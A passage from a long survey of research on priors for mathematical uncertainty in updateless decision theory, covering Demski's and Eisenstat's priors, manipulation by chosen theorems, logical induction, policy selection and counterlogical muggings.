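Hahn judges Demski's prior the closest to satisfactory but shows that it fails the last requirement. Suppose the list has 10^100 sentences. Demski's process in effect tosses a fair coin for each sentence it reaches. After about 2 × 10^99 tosses, it has used up its quota of false sentences and must make the rest true. If it reached the sentences in a uniformly random order, each would have the correct probability, 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. But it tends to reach sentences with short descriptions first, so these get probabilities of about 0.5.

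This failure matters for UDT because the puzzles use facts that are easy to describe, such as the millionth digit of pi. If an agent knew that 90% of statements of some kind were true, and Omega based its offer on a statement of that kind with a short description, the agent would still choose its policy as if the statement had a 50% chance of being true.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a modified version devised by Garrabrant, Demski and Benja Fallenstein. Instead of single sentences, it samples programs that print possibly infinite lists of sentences. It can therefore give positive probability to a theory such as Peano arithmetic, which has infinitely many axioms. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this prior doesn't predict observations as well as Solomonoff's does, although both are built from random programs. The argument is a proof sketch, and its author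 admits that it has a hole.

### Starting from incoherent beliefs

All these constructions aim at coherence, at least in the limit. In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane instead let the reasoner begin with incoherent beliefs about mathematics and reduce the incoherence by ordinary Bayesian learning.

This works, for example, when estimating pi by random sampling. Spreading belief over many possible values of pi is incoherent, because only one is mathematically possible, but each value still implies a prediction. If pi were x, about x/4 of the points scattered at random over a square would land inside the largest circle that fits in it. Applying Bayes' rule to the count improves the estimate, and 10,000 points are usually enough to locate pi to within about 0.03.

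The researcher Cole Wyeth was otherwise sympathetic to the approach but objected that it leaves out the "core engine" of thought. The method needs coherent probabilities for the data under each hypothesis. Sampling provides these for pi, but mathematicians mostly learn by using facts they already know or suspect to constrain what they don't know, and Seidenfeld and his colleagues give no algorithm for doing that. The only developed candidate that Wyeth knew of was logical induction, the 2016 theory of how a computable reasoner should revise its mathematical beliefs. He considered whether a reasoner might also use Bayesian reasoning to decide what to think about and how to update, but couldn't say which prior beliefs would make that process converge.

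For UDT the objection is especially serious, because later learning doesn't repair the beliefs that an updateless agent chooses by.

### Treating a proof as evidence

A UDT agent uses its prior to evaluate in advance every policy for responding to a proof. The prior therefore needs to give reasonable probabilities, and the way the agent's beliefs will change when a proof arrives should also be good according to that prior. *The Two-Update Problem Part 1* reports that none of the priors Demski and Garrabrant had considered met the second requirement. Finding a proof changed the approximation in a separate step that didn't look like conditioning on anything.

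Christiano had noticed a strange consequence, the "paradox of ignorance". Two agents share a prior and want to know whether every number has some property. Each has a machine that checks one number at a time and takes longer on larger numbers. The agent with more computing power has already proved the small cases, so it learns nothing from the machine's early reports. The weaker agent can update on each of those reports, so it may become confident sooner that every number has the property.

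Demski's answer was *Naturalistic Logical Updates*. Let c be a constraint on a set of sentences, such as "exactly one of these is true". A prior P has a naturalistic logical update if, whenever c is a theorem, the conditional probabilities P(· | c is provable) satisfy c. An agent with such a prior can treat a proof as an observation, whether its own theorem-prover or another machine found it.

Such a prior has to treat "c is provable" as a reason to believe c. Demski therefore sampled sentences much as before, but tested their consistency using only a provability logic that assumes whatever is provable in Peano arithmetic is true. Peano arithmetic can't prove this principle about itself. A computer can always decide whether sentences are consistent in this weaker logic, so it can calculate the prior to any accuracy.

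Demski wanted this property so that, when a UDT agent's response to a proof has no appreciable effect on other possible worlds, the agent would respond as an updateful agent does.

One commenter asked why the agent should condition on provability rather than truth. Demski replied that an updateless agent that doesn't trust what its future self will prove would want to remove any built-in rule for believing those proofs. He sketched a UDT agent that searches for the program with the highest expected utility under this prior, but left open whether the agent's beliefs would settle as the proofs accumulated.

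### Steering a belief with true theorems

By May 2016, Demski had shown in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone who chooses which theorems to prove can move such a reasoner's beliefs up and down forever without telling it anything false. The post also includes a simpler version, due mainly to Garrabrant, for reasoners that condition directly on theorems.

Suppose A and B are unrelated sentences, each with probability 1/2. There are four equally likely cases: both are true, only A is true, only B is true, or neither is. A proof of "A implies B" rules out the case where only A is true. A is true in one of the three remaining cases, so its probability falls to 1/3. Each further proof of this kind, with a new unrelated sentence in place of B, halves the odds on A. A proof of "not-A implies B" rules out the case where neither is true, which doubles the odds.

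| Latest theorem | Odds on A | P(A) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 1 | 1/2 |
| A implies B₁ | 1 : 2 | 1/3 |
| A implies B₂ | 1 : 4 | 1/5 |
| A implies B₃ | 1 : 8 | 1/9 |
| Not A implies B₄ | 1 : 4 | 1/5 |
| Not A implies B₅ | 1 : 2 | 1/3 |
| Not A implies B₆ | 1 : 1 | 1/2 |
| Not A implies B₇ | 2 : 1 | 2/3 |

The manipulator has to be selective about what they prove. Proving B₁ too would rule out the case where neither A nor B₁ is true, and raise the probability from 1/3 back to 1/2.

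The manipulator also needs a supply of suitable sentences, and the main work of the proof is to show that it never runs out. Suppose the reasoner gave every provable sentence a probability above 1/2 on the assumption that A is true. It would then give every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2 on the same assumption. Anyone could calculate these probabilities and use them to sort the provable sentences from the refutable ones, but logicians have shown that no computation can do this for all sentences. So some provable sentence B must have a conditional probability P(B | A) of at most 1/2. Because B is provable, "A implies B" is provable too, and conditioning on it multiplies the odds on A by P(B | A):

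P(A and B) / P(not A) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(not A).

The odds therefore fall by at least half. The argument requires only that the probabilities are computable, that they follow the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and that no theorem has probability 0.

Demski compares the effect to learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, the theorem that a ball can be divided into finitely many pieces that fit together into two balls, each the same size as the original. The theorem follows from the axiom of choice, so people who find it incredible may reasonably become less confident of the axiom.

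The result matters even though the beliefs that swing forever concern sentences that the axioms never settle. The same method can make a reasoner badly wrong about a sentence that it will later prove or refute, and it may have to act before then. This can happen without an adversary, since a reasoner that chooses which theorems to look at next might mislead itself. A UDT agent is also vulnerable, because it acts as if it had updated in cases that don't affect other worlds.

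Someone at MIRI suggested that the reasoner's real mistake is to ignore where the proofs come from. An observer who sees someone pick red balls out of a pit should draw a different conclusion about the pit's contents if they know the picker prefers red. Demski agreed but did not yet know how to model this. He also saw that an agent that conditioned on proofs in the way its prior endorsed was open to manipulation, but one that responded to them in a way its prior didn't endorse would want to rewrite itself.

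### Eisenstat's prior

In January 2018 Demski published a solution by Sam Eisenstat in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Eisenstat kept the 2012 idea of drawing sentences at random but reinterpreted the sequence as the order in which nature announces truths. When the reasoner learns a theorem, it conditions on that sentence having been the next announcement, not merely on the theorem being true.

Let μ(S) be the chance of drawing sentence S in a single draw, with μ(S) > 0 for every S. The process rejects a sentence only if it contradicts earlier announcements under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A computer can check for such contradictions by trying the possible combinations of true and false, so it can calculate the prior to any accuracy in finite time.

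As long as the announcements leave A open, A might be the next sentence drawn, and so might "not A". Hence

μ(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ 1 − μ(not A).

If μ(A) is one in a thousand, no series of theorems can push P(A) below one in a thousand without refuting A.

A simplified example shows how the new kind of conditioning weakens the manipulation. Suppose that only A, B and their negations matter, and that each is equally likely to be drawn. Nature announces "A implies B". If the next relevant draw is A or "not A", it settles whether A is true. If it is "not B", A must be false. If it is B, A remains open at even odds. The probability of A is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, compared with 1/3 under the old method. If B and "not B" were each ten times less likely to be drawn than A, the probability would fall only to about 0.48. The probabilities of drawing each sentence add up to 1, so a manipulator who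 keeps introducing new sentences must eventually use ones that are very unlikely to be drawn, and these hardly affect A.

This is also why the beliefs converge. Take a finite set of sentences large enough that the process will almost certainly draw A or "not A" before it draws any open sentence outside the set. Eventually, nature will have announced every relation among the sentences in the set that it ever will. Later theorems can only connect A to sentences outside the set, so they make almost no difference. The limit depends on which sentences nature announces but not on their order. If nature eventually announces every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is fully coherent with arithmetic.

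The bounds are weak for most sentences. One reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version of the argument, pointed out that only finitely many sentences can have a μ above any given level. For all the others, the permitted range is almost the whole interval from 0 to 1. Another reader said the aim was to make the prior "non-trollable, rather than good". The reasoner also does not learn to recognise a manipulator, because it expects the next announcement to come from the same fixed distribution μ, however one-sided the earlier ones have been.

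Alex Appel tried to remove some of these limits in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, posted in February 2018. His version also samples programs that accept or reject sequences of sentences, so that the reasoner can learn which patterns the announcements follow. He soon found a gap in his argument. The reasoner might learn a correct rule and still be nearly certain that it would one day stop applying, because some rules can end up forbidding both a sentence and its negation.

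### Good learning and good policies

Eisenstat's prior is computable and learns from proofs by conditioning. It resists manipulation within limits, and a reasoner using it approaches coherent beliefs about arithmetic. These properties concern what the reasoner will believe after many announcements, whereas UDT chooses a policy using the agent's beliefs from before them.

In the counterlogical mugging, as in Dai's version with a coin, the agent has to judge whether paying makes a favourable prediction more likely, which depends on how its program is related to Omega's. Before the first announcement, Eisenstat's prior contains only the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Those rules give the agent no particular reason to connect "the agent's program pays" with "Omega's program predicts payment", so it would probably see no benefit in paying. Theorems about the two programs would establish the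 connection. But by the time the agent had learned enough theorems to make the connection clear, it might also have learned the digit, and the prior doesn't specify when to stop.

Some mathematical coins would not work. Appel notes that a reasoner that fully respects "and", "or" and "not" can't be uncertain about a complicated formula built from them, even though deciding whether such a formula can be true is sometimes far beyond any real computer. If Omega based its offer on such a formula, the prior would already contain the answer.

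The order of the proofs can also matter, even though it makes no difference in the limit. A UDT agent that adopts its beliefs from some finite stage will keep any distortions the proofs had produced by then. To pay, the agent must give an odd digit a probability above 1/101. Eisenstat's bounds guarantee that the probability stays above this threshold only if the chance of drawing "the millionth digit of pi is odd" in a single draw is more than about 1%, and few sentences can have so high a chance.

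## Logical induction as a source of the prior, 2016 to 2018

A reasoner with Eisenstat's prior takes in theorems one at a time and infers little from each beyond what the theorem rules out. Mathematicians also generalise, so after finding that many even numbers are each the sum of two primes, they expect the next one to be too. Logical induction describes a computable reasoner that learns such patterns, often long before it could prove the individual cases. The reasoner's beliefs at some early stage look like a natural prior for UDT.

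### Prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets new prices each day. If it gives a sentence a probability of 50% on day n, it must buy or sell that sentence's shares at 50 cents that day. A separate process publishes theorems. On day n it might list everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

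A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and places orders. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day, and every share would be worth $1 once the theorem appeared on the list. Its profit would grow without limit, although it had risked only the cost of the shares it bought before then.

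To make this general, let D_n be the list of theorems on day n. Let W be any assignment of true and false to sentences that agrees with the list and respects "and", "or" and "not", and let W(T_n) be the net worth of trader T on day n if W is correct. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T_n) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with D_n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, put the condition roughly in words: no polynomial-time strategy with finite risk tolerance earns unbounded profits.

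Prices depend on trades and trades depend on prices, so a market may not be able to meet this condition. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. With this restriction, they construct an algorithm that satisfies the criterion for any computable process that publishes theorems.

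Many properties of the prices follow from the criterion because some trader could get rich if the prices lacked them. For example, the price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60. The settled prices are also coherent, with every theorem at $1 and every contradiction at $0.

The reasoner can come to trust theorems before it has proofs of them. If a program can efficiently list a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest. If certain distant digits of pi can't be predicted efficiently, the reasoner learns to give about 10% to the claim that such a digit is a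 7, and keeps to this until it can calculate the digit.

The theory also assigns probabilities to observations that mathematics doesn't determine, such as the results of an experiment. If new symbols represent these observations as a string of bits x, the settled prices give x a probability of at least C × M(x), where M is a version of Solomonoff's universal prior and C is a positive constant. The theory therefore covers both the weights on programs and the beliefs about what programs do, the two parts of the prior that Dai's algorithm needed.

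Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold in the limit or asymptotically, with poor bounds on how long the reasoner takes to reach good beliefs. They also note that their algorithm is not a method for making decisions.

### Deciding by the latest prices

The simplest way to turn a logical inductor into a decision-maker is to calculate each action's expected utility from the inductor's current prices and take the action with the highest. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes two ways this fails.

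First, an agent doesn't observe what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose that in each round it can take $5 or $10, and its utility is proportional to the money. Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor that leads the agent to take $5 in every round. One trader starts with most of the wealth and bets that taking $10 would yield nothing, but the bets are void if the agent takes $5. The agent takes $5 because of the resulting prices, so the bets are always void. The trader therefore never loses any wealth and can make the same bets in the next round.

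A standard remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at random to find out what it does. A random action can be disastrous, and it gives misleading evidence when others are predicting the agent. In Garrabrant's example, the agent takes either 5 or 10 points and also receives a bonus of 100 points times the probability its own inductor gave to its taking the 5. An agent that reliably took the 5 would score about 105. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so the bonus in an exploration round is the same whichever action the agent takes. The agent therefore learns that taking the 10 scores five points more, settles on it, and loses nearly all of the bonus.

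The second obstacle concerns facts that the agent has already worked out. Each round has a bit b that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows b, but a powerful predictor does not. When b is 1, the agent receives up to 100 extra points, in proportion to the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the 5 if b were 0.

| Policy | Score when b = 0 | Score when b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
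| Always take the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the 5 when b = 0 and the 10 when b = 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

An agent that knows b is 0 has nothing to gain from taking the 5. If it knows b is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done if b were 0. It therefore always takes the 10, although before learning b it would have wanted to commit to the other policy. Garrabrant points out that such situations are common. People with nothing to hide may accept some social disadvantage to behave as they would if they had a secret, and much of poker consists of such behavior.

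If b were an ordinary coin, UDT would solve the problem by returning to the even odds in the agent's prior. But a logical inductor doesn't get its beliefs on day n by conditioning a fixed distribution on the theorems proved so far, so it has no such prior to return to, though it does have its prices from earlier days.

### Choosing a policy from early beliefs

Demski suggested using those prices in *Predictable Exploration*, where he called the idea "a hackish version of logical updatelessness", and developed it in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017). Suppose the agent has time to run a logical inductor until day n. It chooses a much earlier day f(n) and proceeds in two steps:

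1. Using the prices of day f(n), it finds the policy π with the highest expected utility, conditional on its selecting π. Each policy is a program that takes in a full set of prices and returns an action.
2. It runs the inductor until day n and takes the action that π returns for that day's prices.

In the counterlogical mugging, the agent has worked out by day n that the digit has the parity for which it is asked to pay. But if calculating the digit was too hard for the market of day f(n), that day's prices still treat both parities as possible, and paying has the higher expected value under those prices. As n grows, the agent comes to choose a policy of paying.

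The method also works on Drescher's problem of an agent that can simulate its predictor. If f(n) is early enough, the predictor can reproduce the calculation that selects the policy, so the agent does best by selecting a policy that takes one box. In the earlier model of this problem, an agent limited to proofs in Peano arithmetic could not verify that a predictor using stronger axioms was sound. According to a comment under *Predictable Exploration*, a logical inductor can come to trust such a predictor even when the inductor's calculations are shorter than the predictor's.

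These results apply to an endless series of problems in which the early day f(n) gets later and later. For any single decision, the agent uses the prices of one day, and the criterion does not constrain those prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Someone could set every price on day 23 to zero and still have a logical inductor. Two logical inductors could therefore give the favourable parity such different early probabilities that an agent using one would pay Omega and an agent using the other would refuse.

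Specifying the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, instead of allowing any logical inductor, would not make the early prices reliable. By any given day the algorithm has reached only finitely many sentences, and it prices the rest at zero, so on a sufficiently early day "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" both have a price of zero. Early prices can also be inconsistent with each other. In an example from the 2016 paper, the prices on day 17 might give "A and B" a probability of 12% and B alone only 1%, which would make A 1,200% probable given B. Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional probabilities at 100%, and their asymptotic results still hold, but those results don't assure an agent that day 17's conditional expectations are a sound basis for choosing a policy.

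A later f(n) improves the agent's understanding of what its policies would do, but also gives the traders time to calculate the digit. Demski regards this as a real trade-off. To accept the mugging for digits that are easier to calculate, the agent has to decide while it still takes stranger possibilities seriously. The method "provides no guidance" on how late f(n) should be, and Demski calls it a dirty trick, though one that handled more problems than any other he knew of.

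In some problems, an agent can know too much even if it doesn't wait to choose its policy. Suppose a designer ran an agent only after confirming that it would plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers, but it would rather plant them than never have existed. It will choose to plant them if the early market's prices still leave its existence uncertain. If the designer gave the inductor axioms about the agent or any sensory data, the prices may already have reflected the agent's existence before it could choose a policy.

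Another problem, Troll Bridge, seems to defeat the method for every choice of f(n). An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses only because it is exploring. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only when exploring, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. So if the claim is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this conditional about a claim can prove the claim itself. The agent therefore concludes that crossing leads to an explosion and does not cross. Demski only sketches the proof, but argues that any f(n) that keeps growing will eventually reach a day when the market has found the proof.

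Richard Ngo, in a comment on Demski's post, asked why the agent shouldn't use an even earlier day, f(f(n)), to decide how to use day f(n). Demski answered that it would be better to respect human intuitions about which facts to be updateless about, because an agent that is too updateless may hand control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that is too updateful may miss chances to cooperate. *Predictable Exploration* had already considered a hierarchy of stages and found that it still left open which stage was the earliest to trust with power.

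### An average over many problems

Demski had earlier tried to get an updateless choice without using ignorant beliefs. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) assumes that the agent has a solution to Garrabrant's first obstacle, a set of axioms C that correctly implies what would have happened if the agent had followed another strategy. These axioms don't help directly with the counterlogical mugging, because even perfect axioms won't imply that paying would have changed a digit of pi.

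Demski's solution treats each problem as one in an endless sequence. Before each decision, the agent uses C to calculate the average utility that each strategy on a finite list would have earned so far. It switches strategies only if another's average is higher by more than a small margin ε. Demski proves that the agent's average eventually comes within ε of the best strategy's if each strategy's average converges and the effects of early mistakes fade over time.

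If Omega repeats the mugging with successive digits of pi, an agent that pays gains an average of about $4,950 a round, the same as the expected value of paying in the original mugging. The agent can know each digit and still pay, because it compares strategies over all the digits.

But if the sequence contains only the rounds with even digits, in which Omega asks for money, paying loses $100 every time and the agent learns to refuse, even though the request may be exactly the same in both cases. Demski concludes that the sequence "plays a role similar to the prior in UDT", since it fixes the range of possibilities that the agent prepares for. He suggests choosing the broader sequence when nothing favours a narrower one, but doesn't expect to find a good "universal problem sequence" analogous to the universal prior.

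In the discussion, one commenter described the averaging as introducing artificial uncertainty about mathematics. Demski thought it was more like pretending not to know which problem in the sequence one had reached. That replaces ignorance about the digit with ignorance about one's place in the sequence, and the method still requires someone to choose the sequence.

### Thin logical priors

Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* states what UDT would need from a theory of mathematical reasoning. The argument starts from reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if it has no reason to replace its own way of making decisions. An updateful agent is not reflectively stable in the counterfactual mugging. Seeing tails changes only its beliefs, but it then chooses as if it had stopped caring about the heads world. Before the toss, it therefore has the same reason to restrain its later self as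 it would have to restrain someone with different goals.

UDT's fixed prior over worlds removes this conflict for observations. Benson-Tilsen then repeats the argument for calculations, each of which removes weight from some mathematically impossible worlds and so shifts the agent's interests again. To remain stable, the agent would need a fixed prior over mathematical facts as well. Benson-Tilsen credits the name "thin prior" to a colleague, Jessica, and sets four requirements for one:

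- It should be updateless. When the agent spends longer calculating the prior more precisely, the prior shouldn't start penalising worlds for violating further mathematical facts.
- It should contain sensible beliefs about what each policy would bring about.
- It should let the agent learn from the results of calculations, however much computing time becomes available.
- It should be thin rather than small. A small prior is a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once and uses to decide what to compute next, with those computations deciding what comes after.

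Demski's policy selection comes close to using a small prior. An agent with a small prior is probably stable, but only trivially, because it does whatever looked best at one moment. Designers want stability so that they can know how the agent will behave, and they learn very little about that from this kind of stability. Benson-Tilsen would still accept a small prior if it contained enough information for the agent to learn from later computations and its designers understood it well.

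The first two requirements are hard to satisfy together because, as with Eisenstat's prior, the calculations that show the agent how its program is related to Omega's may also reveal the digit. The prior would need to become more accurate about the two programs without containing any more information about the digit, and no theory separates these kinds of fact.

The third requirement adds to the difficulty. Let o be a list of results of computations, and let P[o](φ) be the probability of a sentence φ in a world where the computations come out as o specifies. An agent can learn by calculating for as long as it likes and adding the results to o. The prior itself should be able to return P[o](φ) in a time that is reasonable for the length of o. It therefore has to respond sensibly to the entry "the digit is odd" without calculating the digit, including when the entry is false. If P behaves like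 an ordinary prior, adding a result ψ obeys the usual rule,

P[o ∪ {ψ}](φ) = P[o](φ and ψ) / P[o](ψ).

Benson-Tilsen also allows a more general P that breaks this rule, in case conditioning is the wrong way to suppose that a computation has a different result.

A variant of logical induction at first appears to meet these requirements. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on new axioms produces a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. One can therefore build a universal inductor, which receives no theorems and maintains a proper probability distribution at every stage. Conditioning it on the axioms of arithmetic makes it reason about arithmetic, so it resembles a fixed prior with a separate stream of evidence.

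This approach has a problem because the traders also do computations. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of the 10^100th binary digit of pi. Suppose the inductor is conditioned on just enough arithmetic to define pi and the number 10^100. On day 10, it will at best assign a probability of about 1/2 to the digit being 0. On day 10^100, that probability will be close to 0 or 1, whichever is correct, because some traders have computed the digit "behind the scenes" and moved the price. This happens even though the inductor has been given no more axioms. There is then no reasonable way to recover the probabilities the inductor would have assigned if the computation had gone the other way.

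The prior could acceptably contain some mathematics from the start, because the agent would refuse any mugging that used those facts. The instability comes from learning new mathematical facts. In ordinary probability theory, the maximum entropy distribution represents the information one has and adds nothing to it. Benson-Tilsen would like an equivalent for mathematical information and asks, "how can you meta-think without doing any actual thinking?" He concedes that the answer may depend on human judgments about what would follow from an act, in which case mathematics alone would not determine it.

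One reader agreed about the human judgments but thought there should be a solution if the prior only had to avoid being actively bad. The reader also considered the hidden updating a serious problem for the theory of belief, apart from decisions. Some traders might be reasoners with their own aims that would predict badly on purpose to influence whoever relied on the prices, which could make a logical inductor's early beliefs worse than ignorant.

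### Inside a false supposition

Benson-Tilsen's problem assumes that it makes sense to ask what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, which Alex Appel wrote in May 2018 after a discussion with Demski, questions this assumption by examining how a universal inductor handles a counterlogical mugging. In this version, Omega asks the agent for $1 if a distant binary digit of pi is 0. If the digit is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid had it been 0.

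Suppose the inductor has run for so long that it is practically certain of the digit. If the digit is 1, the agent adopts the policy of paying on a 0. It doesn't expect to be asked, so the promise costs it almost nothing, and Omega gives it $2. If the digit is 0, the agent refuses to pay. It therefore collects the reward when the digit really is 1, but never pays for a reward it would have received only in an impossible world. In effect, it pays only when it sees a digit other than the one it expected, from which it can infer that it is inside a false supposition.

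Appel concludes that there is no clean way to suppose that the digit is 0. A natural objection is that if the digit really were 0, the inductor's calculation would return 0, so it would find nothing wrong. But a universal inductor includes traders that use every efficient method. Appel lists traders that use undiscovered algorithms, work on encrypted data, estimate the digits by random sampling, or check themselves and report an error if a bit changes unexpectedly. To make them all consistently return the wrong digit, Omega would have to alter everything connected with them, and eventually all of mathematics.

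Omega could instead change only the calculations of pi that it recognises. Suppose the digit is 1 and two inductors are both sure of it. The first relies on traders whose methods Omega fails to recognise, so in Omega's simulation it still believes the digit is 1, notices the discrepancy and pays. The second relies on traders that Omega can alter, so in the simulation it believes the digit is 0 and refuses. Omega rewards only the first, although in reality both have the same beliefs about the digit. Appel considers this test unfair because Omega rewards the details of how the agent thinks and also tampers with its prior.

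Appel accepts that an agent might modify itself or select a policy in advance, but he denies that there is a principled way to do it, since the best modification depends on how Omega constructs its simulation. This objection weakens the case for a thin prior only if the false supposition depends on such details. The 2012 two-world argument about an AI writing its successor doesn't involve simulations, and an AI that gives both parities equal odds will still prefer a successor that Omega counts as paying.

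Appel also disputes that an updateless agent should know as little as possible when it chooses. Suppose Omega offers $2 if a bit is 1 in return for $1 if it is 0, and the agent can first look at another bit that matches the deciding bit 75% of the time. An agent that always pays expects 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. An agent that looks, and pays only if the other bit is 1, expects 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625. Looking helps as long as Omega keeps the other bit the same when it imagines the deciding bit coming out differently. The agent should therefore learn everything that the predictor will hold fixed, and only then choose a policy. Appel's proof uses ordinary probabilities and doesn't quite apply to logical inductors. If the principle carries over, the right amount of ignorance depends on the predictor, and a general theory of reasoning couldn't settle it in advance.

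A commenter in another LessWrong discussion traced the difficulty to logic itself. The commenter argued that a theory like Peano arithmetic is "already updateful" because it can learn that a sentence is true. Basing updateless reasoning on such a theory might be as futile as basing it on probabilities the agent has already updated. The commenter suspected that something else would have to replace standard logic but did not know what.

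### Gains that don't depend on the odds

Some updateless choices need less than this from a prior. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguishes "all-upside" choices, which benefit the agent in the situation it is in, from "mixed-upside" choices, which benefit other possible versions of it.

Taking one box from a predictor that the agent can simulate is all-upside, because it leaves the agent richer. The agent doesn't need the right odds on whether the box is full, only some confidence that the prediction will match its policy. Paying in the counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside, because it leaves the agent worse off and the case for it depends on the agent's prior.

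One commenter objected that in both cases the gains go to a different possible self. On this view, the agent that simulates its predictor and sees an empty box gains nothing by taking it, and differs from the mugged agent only in that its choice can rule out the world in which it sees the empty box. Demski accepted this description, but said that ruling out worlds is definitely an improvement in all-upside choices and a gamble in mixed-upside ones. He regards choices that are good "regardless of how the chances shift around" as much more objective when the agent's "real prior" over mathematics is unclear.

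Demski therefore suggests handling all-upside choices and gambles with separate mechanisms. Some decision theories already make the all-upside choices and decline the gambles. A mechanism for the all-upside cases might have strong guarantees, and a weaker, messier one such as policy selection could handle the rest. Several years later he still found the distinction useful but reported no significant results from it, and he did not know how to combine the all-upside kind with logical induction.

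Another commenter thought the gambles were unavoidable, arguing that an agent that could rewrite itself before the mugging would choose to become one that pays, so an AI would soon abandon any theory that declined such gambles. Demski replied that reflective consistency might be incompatible with logical uncertainty, and that one could still make progress by working out which parts of updatelessness were worth keeping.

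The same discussion includes a small model of why mathematical gambles are hard. The agent searches short proofs, Omega searches medium-length ones, and settling the digit takes a long proof. The agent appears to pay for the right reason, but it pays only because it can't work out what refusing would lead to. It can't prove that the digit is hard, so for all it knows, there is a medium-length proof that the digit never calls for payment, in which case Omega would reward every agent, including those that refuse. Demski answered that a logical inductor could guess from experience that a digit was hard and act on the guess. The commenter agreed that this might work if the agent spent a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor program, but Demski pointed out that the inductor's beliefs after so short a time could be terrible.

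## Whether an updateless agent with a broad prior can learn

A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so an agent that must discover what kind of world it lives in needs a broad prior. Solomonoff's universal prior is about as broad as a prior can be. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that this breadth can stop an updateless agent from learning, even if the agent has no difficulty with mathematics.

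The claim that a UDT agent pays in the counterfactual mugging assumes that the agent has learned that it faces this offer, and that nothing else in its prior affects the choice. Demski finds the second assumption implausible for a broad prior, because some worlds in that prior will contain something that responds to how the agent treats Omega, and the agent will keep giving those worlds their original weight.

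### The same coin every week

Demski's first example is a mugging that never ends. A coin lands tails, and you pay Omega $100. A week later Omega returns, makes the same request about the same toss, and explains that it will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated you in the tails world and paid you $10,000 for every week in which the simulated you paid.

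Repetition doesn't change the result under UDT. Suppose utility is proportional to money and the agent discounts later weeks enough to keep the totals finite. Under the prior, each week's payment has an expected value of $4,950 before discounting. The discount reduces the gain and the cost by the same factor, so the best policy is to pay every week. After two years the agent has paid $10,400 and keeps paying.

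Demski expects many readers who would pay once to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega uses a binary digit of pi instead of a coin. In the comments under the essay, Wei Dai thought UDT's behaviour here was fine. Another reader saw no difference between this and a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. A third would always pay if Omega used a coin but leaned towards never paying if it used pi, because a different digit would conflict with other things they knew about the universe. Demski conceded that the example conveys the intuition only to people who already have it.

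Readers who are unmoved by this example have a good case. The agent knows what situation it is in, and anyone who accepts the original mugging has already agreed to make sacrifices for a world that didn't happen. The example would show a failure to learn more clearly if it involved a world the agent should never have taken so seriously.

### Lizard World

In Demski's second example, your prior gives a 50% chance that you will end up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and will reward you greatly if your policy agrees with updateful decision theory. They make an exception for the decision to please them, since their offer is itself a kind of counterfactual mugging. If the reward is large enough, UDT will refuse to pay Omega on Earth.

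A short calculation shows how large it has to be. Let e be the prior weight of Lizard World and R the reward, in dollars. Paying Omega gains an average of $4,950 if you are on Earth and forfeits R if you are in Lizard World, so UDT refuses to pay when

e × R > (1 − e) × 4,950.

Apart from the 50%, the figures below are an illustration and don't come from Demski.

| Prior weight of Lizard World | Reward above which UDT refuses to pay on Earth |
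|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,950 |
| 0.001 | about $4.95 million |
| 0.000001 | about $4.95 billion |

Even if the agent lives on Earth for fifty years and no longer doubts where it is, its choice stays the same. Given this evidence, it follows the part of its policy that covers Earth, but it chose that part by comparing the two worlds at their prior weights. An agent that updated on being on Earth, but not on the coin's result, would pay Omega. People who say that a UDT agent pays seem to have this second agent in mind, though it has updated on nearly everything it knows.

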